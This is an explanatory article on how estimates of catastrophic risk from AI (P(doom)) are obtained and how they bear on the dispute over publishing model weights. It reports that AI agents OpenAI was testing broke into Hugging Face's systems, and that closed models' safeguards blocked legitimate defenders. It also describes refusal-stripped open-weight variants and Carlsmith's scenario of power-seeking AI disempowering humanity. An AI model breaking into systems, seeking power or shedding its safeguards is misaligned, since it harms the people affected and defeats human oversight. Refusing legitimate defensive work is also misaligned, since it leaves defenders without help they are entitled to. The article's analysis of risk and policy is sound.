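# Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI and positions on releasing model weights

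## What P(doom) and open weights mean

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download. In the dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, people on both sides cite the danger of catastrophe, though they often mean different catastrophes.

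### P(doom) and the catastrophes it covers

P(doom) uses the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. For more than a decade it remained shorthand within that community and among some AI researchers. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the field's most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. Published estimates now range from below 0.01 per cent to above 99 per cent.

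There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so each figure is a judgement. It can change with the elicitation, the procedure used to obtain the number, including the wording and format of the question. It also depends on what the speaker counts as doom. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano put about 20 per cent on AI taking over, but about 50 per cent on humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could be listed as his P(doom). Other figures are conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming that some stated event has occurred. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50 per cent if someone builds superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. His unconditional figure would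 be lower unless he thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive.

A global catastrophe is harm on a very large scale that humanity would survive. It differs from an existential catastrophe more in whether the harm is permanent than in how many people die. An engineered virus that killed tens of millions of people would be a global catastrophe if societies could recover from it. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove might kill far fewer people and still be existential, because the loss would be permanent.

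Public statements tend to group extinction with lesser catastrophes. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The difference matters a good deal for a decision about releasing weights, because someone can put P(doom) near zero and still expect criminals to use AI in an attack with mass casualties, or put it at 50 per cent for reasons unrelated to criminals.

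Those reasons usually concern one of a few routes to disaster. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Concentration of power means that a few companies, governments or individuals gain lasting dominance by controlling AI. Any of these could end in a global or an existential catastrophe, and publishing a model's weights may make some of them more likely and others less likely.

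### What a developer hands over with the weights

A language model is a very large calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training starts with weights that encode nothing useful and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. This takes enormous computing power. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training it took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone who downloads the finished weights can skip the training and pay only to run the model, though the largest open-weight models need servers far more powerful than a home computer.

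The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service, whether a chat application or an interface for other companies' software. Most frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time, are closed.

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the public receives. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open source traditionally means publishing code, data and methods so that others can inspect and rebuild the system. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so the recipient can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. Such a release is comparable to a free program without its source code, except that the recipient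 can continue training the model.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Epoch AI's database lists some as unrestricted, some as restricted in use and some as non-commercial. These terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. For safety, therefore, whether people can obtain the weights matters more than what the licence permits. Companies also change their policies on releasing weights. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported by the Japanese technology site @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3 and then returned to open release with gpt-oss, while Meta, after years of open-weight Llama models, kept its Muse Spark closed.

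### Why release is hard to correct

Developers use trained refusals, filters, and monitoring of use as safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help. The dispute over open weights centres on how much of this protection remains once a model's weights are published. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, describes three losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

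The first is oversight. A developer that keeps its weights closed processes every request on its own machines, so it can look for signs that someone is preparing an attack and ban their account. It can't do this when someone runs a copy of the model on private hardware, because it doesn't see the requests.

The second loss concerns the safeguards inside the model. People who hold the weights can and do remove trained refusals by training the model further. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss after its release in August 2025, and thousands of such variants of advanced models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Further training for an innocent purpose also sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals, and standard tests often miss the change.

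Finally, a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. It can publish a better version and ask people to use it, but the old copies remain in circulation and anyone can pass them on. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can switch it off or quickly repair it for every user.

Keeping weights closed does not make a model safe. Users find ways around closed models' safeguards too, and stolen weights would be as far outside the developer's control as published ones. But while the weights stay private, the developer has a chance to notice a failure and respond. A mistaken decision to withhold weights is also easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to publish them, because the developer can still publish later.

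### What people claim for release

The same properties underlie much of the case for open weights. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, without sending confidential records to anyone. Users can retrain a model for a minority language or a specialist task. Because nobody can withdraw the model, a business can build on it without fearing that a supplier will raise the price, change the model's behaviour or discontinue it. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation and dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, and adds that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to weights.

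Competition is the other main argument for open weights, and prices partly support it. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always get as far in the attack. These prices are also for attacks, and low prices help attackers as well as small firms.

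Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the wider economic contribution of open-weight models, so they relied on estimates from related fields. A 2021 European Commission study valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and a 2024 study estimated that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national output in the long run. These figures make a benefit from open weights plausible but don't measure it. Open-source software is a limited comparison because it comes with the full code and has had decades to spread.

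In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. @IT reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The episode shows that safeguards on closed models sometimes obstruct legitimate defenders. It is weaker evidence that weights have to be public, since a developer could instead give vetted defenders fuller access to a closed model. Industry support for openness is still broad. A letter against restrictions on open models, published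 in July 2026, was signed by 235 companies within days.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models is months. If it were years, releasing open-weight models would add little to what closed services already offered.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In April 2026, for instance, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

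The four-month estimate uses a lenient criterion. Because the scores carry statistical error, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading closed companies also do not always release their best models, so a comparison of available models can leave out the most capable ones.

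For cyberattacks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, and also tested them on simulated networks, one of which required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the short-task results more because it had fewer networks to test on, and it warns against inferring other abilities from cyber skills. The networks also lacked active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

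A lag measured in months can understate the difference in capability when the best models improve in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the models from before that jump, but AISI says this result does not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

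Later measurements do not settle whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is growing. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index, which differs from AISI's measure. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could reach nine months as they lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of Western models. It also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on another index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. A few days later Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. Both findings can be correct if closed models have recently improved very fast, because an open-weight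 model can match an earlier closed model's score within a short time even as the current leader's advantage in points grows. Most of these measurements fall between three and seven months, and Epoch AI's caveats suggest that the true lag is more likely to be above that range than below it.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use it to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, a release decision concerns how much a model's public weights would add to existing dangers. This marginal risk is the difference between the risk if the developer releases the weights and the risk if it does not.

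P(doom) is an estimate of the overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI. People who share a high estimate may still disagree about releasing model weights. One may think every release makes catastrophe more likely. Another may fear most that a handful of companies will control the technology, and so want weights published. A third may think the outcome depends on what the leading laboratories build, and that open-weight models a few months behind them hardly change it.

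## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are obtained

Some probabilities of AI catastrophe come from surveys of thousands of researchers, and others from small groups of forecasters who debate before they answer. A few people have split the catastrophe into steps and multiplied the probabilities of each step. The most widely circulated figures come from remarks in interviews and posts. The way a question is phrased affects the results of all these methods, sometimes more than differences between the respondents do.

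### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known series of surveys. The group's *FAQ* on the method lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how the 2023 round worked. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and wrote to 18,459 working email addresses that October. The invitations offered $50 and kept the topic vague, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. In all, 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. Respondents typed in their own percentages, and those who got a direct question about extinction saw one of three wordings at random. Their answers, now of historical interest, were these:

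| Outcome in the question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

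The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A journalist can therefore report "one in twenty" or "one in six" from the same answers.

Researchers asked about human extinction caused by a failure to control AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction caused by AI advances, as in 2022. The first event is a case of the second, so it can't be more probable. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. But the versions were assigned at random, and the 3.2-point difference between the means is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture.

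Respondents also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would one day exist and divide 100 per cent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they put 9 per cent on the extremely bad outcomes, for which the question gave human extinction as an example. This is well below the 14 to 19 per cent from the direct questions, although assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk. The mean was lower perhaps because respondents also had to assign probabilities to the other outcomes.

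Framing affected answers about dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the date they gave for the same chance of full automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. Another is that a survey may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

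Grace and colleagues looked for differences between the 15 per cent who replied and those who did not, and found none that would change the results much. They concede that people who build AI may have no particular skill at forecasting. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that framing the question around extinction promotes the idea.

The newest round of the AI Impacts survey appeared in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, so its figures are also dated. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. For the general wording of the question, the median estimate rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. AI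 Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds participants.

The rise of a couple of points in the mean describes the change better than the doubling of the median. People answering such questions favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a small share of respondents change their answers. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. In the newer round, with all three wordings pooled, 51 per cent did. Researchers differ from one another by far more than the mean rose. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives a median of 10 per cent, with a quarter of researchers at or below 1 per cent and another quarter at or above 25.

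Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk field gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several possible explanations for the gap between this audience and AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked a band instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. The data are not enough to separate these causes.

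*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. Language models learn from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their agreement with the researchers' latest median is probably not independent evidence.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tries to get more considered answers by having participants give reasons and face criticism. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were domain experts, who knew about a particular danger such as nuclear weapons, biological risks or AI, and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups forecast the large risks and dozens of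 nearer-term events.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, as 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses about the same threshold for catastrophic risk. However, a definition based on deaths would exclude a permanent dictatorship that killed fewer people.

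The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The groups were proportionally further apart on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes medians from The Economist. AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.1 and 0.38 per cent. All these figures predate ChatGPT's release and are not current estimates.

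The superforecasters' track record is a reason to trust their estimates, but it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and no one can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people to find out why such groups disagree, in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer.

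The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that neither side moved much towards the other. The institute expected that resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would close about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. These figures are now dated, but they still make it hard to attribute the dispute to confusion about terms, because the participants had time, incentives to listen and a shared definition, and remained more than a hundredfold apart.

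The Forecasting Research Institute's current figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which periodically surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

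The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe under slow progress at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster must also estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted the median estimates for 2100 and ignored anything between the two scenarios would arrive at 6 per cent if they thought the scenarios equally likely, or 2.8 per cent if they gave rapid progress a one-in-ten chance. Neither number would be a P(doom) in the strict sense, because most of humanity could survive the catastrophe.

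The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such harm from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Superforecasters had been more optimistic than experts about extinction in 2022, but in 2026 they were slightly more pessimistic about smaller harms. Rapid progress also led the median expert to give roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This estimate is relevant to concentration of power, but does not cover whether the change would be permanent.

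Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored for decades, so organisers sometimes ask panelists to predict what the other panelists will think. A panelist who expects 60 per cent of the panel to call an event likely is not giving that event a 60 per cent chance. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report after presenting answers to such a question as ordinary probabilities.

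### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to ask what would have to happen first. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for catastrophes before 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them achieve their aims. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

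| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
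| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |

Carlsmith multiplied a series of conditional probabilities and got about 5 per cent in 2021, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Both estimates are dated, but his method is still a standard way to reason about the risk of AI catastrophe.

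In the right-hand column, changing one premise by 10 points moves the product by about a point at most. Errors in the same direction across several premises have a much larger effect. Adding 10 points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12.0 per cent, and subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. These results differ by a factor of more than six, although a reader could call either set of inputs reasonable. A 10-point change has the most effect on the product when it is made to the premises with the lowest probabilities, because 10 points is a larger proportion of 40 than of 80.

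People also find it hard to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. By the fifth premise, the reader must imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power against their operators' wishes and done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who is still thinking of present-day AI will give too low a number. Dividing the scenario into more steps can also lower the overall probability, since few people give a step 99 per cent even when they have little doubt about it. But vivid premises can make the whole sequence feel more probable than it is, as the wording about control may have done in the AI Impacts survey.

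Carlsmith's calculation covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out others, such as an engineered epidemic or a government that uses obedient AI to stay in power permanently. If his numbers were right, total P(doom) would therefore be higher than 5 per cent. His intermediate result for a disaster with over $1 trillion of damage is 13.5 per cent, more than twice the figure for the existential outcome.

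The method is most useful for showing where people disagree. Suppose two readers accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except the one for how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. If one puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 90, their totals are 1.3 and 11.6 per cent, and they know which technical question they disagree on. Yoshua Bengio made a rougher calculation of this kind in 2023. He said he based his 20 per cent estimate partly on a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI itself, or people using it, would act against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two figures gives more than 25 per cent, so he must have considered other factors too.

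### Figures from interviews and posts

Most well-known values of P(doom) come with no calculation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01 per cent in 2024, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.9 per cent or more within a hundred years, also in 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said zero. Newspapers and websites still list these older figures beside recent ones, as though everyone had answered the same question.

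The missing details can change a single person's number severalfold. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that his own impression of the danger was above 50 per cent, but that his estimate fell to 10–20 per cent when he took other people's views into account. Either figure could appear as his P(doom), and a reader who sees only one will badly misjudge how alarmed he is.

More recent statements have similar problems. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving likened the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative and include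 too many members of safety teams. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) points out that Irving did not give a time period for his estimate in the interview.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the estimate depends on that condition, Williams could hold it and still expect governments to prevent the disaster. The Anthropic researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, from September 2026, also specified an outcome and a period, with everyone dead within ten years. Few public figures are this clear. Even when they are, listeners can't tell from an interview whether the speaker has weighed the alternatives or just picked a number that conveys alarm.

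### How much of the range comes from the question

The most extreme effect of question format comes from 2023 work by Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor approaching a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who saw the odds of some rare events before answering gave much lower estimates. A drop by a factor of nearly a million would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million.

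People who rarely deal with tiny probabilities may write "1 per cent" or "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely". The reference events show them how much rarer an unlikely event can be, but may also pull their estimates down towards the examples the researchers chose. It is hard to say which estimate, the one given with the reference events or the one given without them, reflects what people believed beforehand, if either does. Specialists may be harder to sway. Grace and colleagues note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and so doubt that more examples would lower the estimates radically. That evidence is indirect, and a survey that showed AI researchers the same reference events would be a better test.

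Asking AI researchers what worries them most leaves a very different impression from asking them for the probability of catastrophe. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

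People who agree about the risk can give very different figures if their estimates cover different periods. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent in every decade, the chance over a century would be about 65 per cent, so one person could say 10 and another 65 while holding the same view. Figures can also differ because some estimates are conditional on a particular event. Someone who accepts Irving's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of doom if superintelligence arrives, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of its arriving this century, should give about 20 per cent for the century, plus any risk they see from less capable systems.

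The adversarial collaboration shows how much the definition can matter. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. For an event in which more than 60 per cent of humans die within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted a major decline in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause an irrecoverable disaster this century, but they were evidently not confident that it would turn out well, which is not apparent from a P(doom) of 0.12 per cent alone.

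Differences of this kind could explain much of the gap between estimates of 10 and 50 per cent, but not plausibly the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. For an added condition to bring Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent below LeCun's 0.01 per cent, Yampolskiy would have to give the condition itself less than about one chance in 10,000 of being met. For a shorter period to do the same, he would have to expect almost none of the danger to fall within it. The two men disagree about whether people can keep control of very capable machines.

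The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI catastrophe, giving them all the same definition (extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future) and the same deadline of 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported the results in November 2026. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. Another group declined to give an estimate because they think nobody knows enough to make one.

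## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base burdensome policies on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They accept such forecasts as research and think they might help private companies, but they object to using them to justify laws that force burdens on people. One of their examples is a restriction on open-weight models, which would make the people and firms who benefit from those models give them up because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

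### Frequencies, theories and track records

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to how often similar events have happened, to a tested theory, or to a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers, the reference class, have accidents. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal points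 out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to these deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply only to current technology.

Theory can help estimate the risk of events nobody has observed, such as an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their frequency to that of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no equivalent data or theory for an AI catastrophe. Some have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

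The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record, but a record would have to be extremely long to show whether someone overstates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. For the better forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher on accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard measures. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent, and even there the two forecasts differ by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other questions hides the difference.

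The figures are this large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores on 99 per cent of the questions would be identical, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough, since the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen and the accurate one only five. An organiser can't know the true probabilities but could choose events that everyone considers very unlikely. Systematic overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, and their argument depends mainly on the missing reference class. A forecaster who did well on a thousand questions about earthquakes and coups would not have shown any skill at judging whether people can control superintelligence.

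Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting or safety research. Their other reason is that the logarithmic score infinitely penalises anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind has a reason to report something near the top of it. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or almost nothing should report about 1 per cent. That average is the right number for weighing a policy's drawbacks against its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Readers who put that burden on the companies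 building the technology will not accept this, and better forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how officials use the numbers is harder to answer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. They say this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic. Khan used the number to express a vague feeling, much like the vague fear that experts had quantified in the first place.

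*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay from 2025, sets out the view of AI behind the two authors' scepticism. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whichever forecast proves right. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. This position also relies on a forecast about the pace of change, and criminals may adopt AI faster than hospitals and banks because they have less reason to be careful.

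### Replies from forecasters

Unlike some critics of P(doom), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended probabilities for one-off events. On this view, a probability expresses how strongly someone expects an event given what they know, so it does not require a long series of repetitions. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, should still give heads a probability of 50 per cent, although they know less about that coin than about a fair one. The probability alone does not show how much the person knows, which can matter as much as the number for policy decisions.

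Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid numbers still make claims about likelihood, in words that others interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor do so when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay similarly objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

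A decision can also imply an upper limit on the risk, though not an estimate of it. A government that allows a developer to publish weights acts as if the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit. But officials may allow a release only because they have no legal power to stop it.

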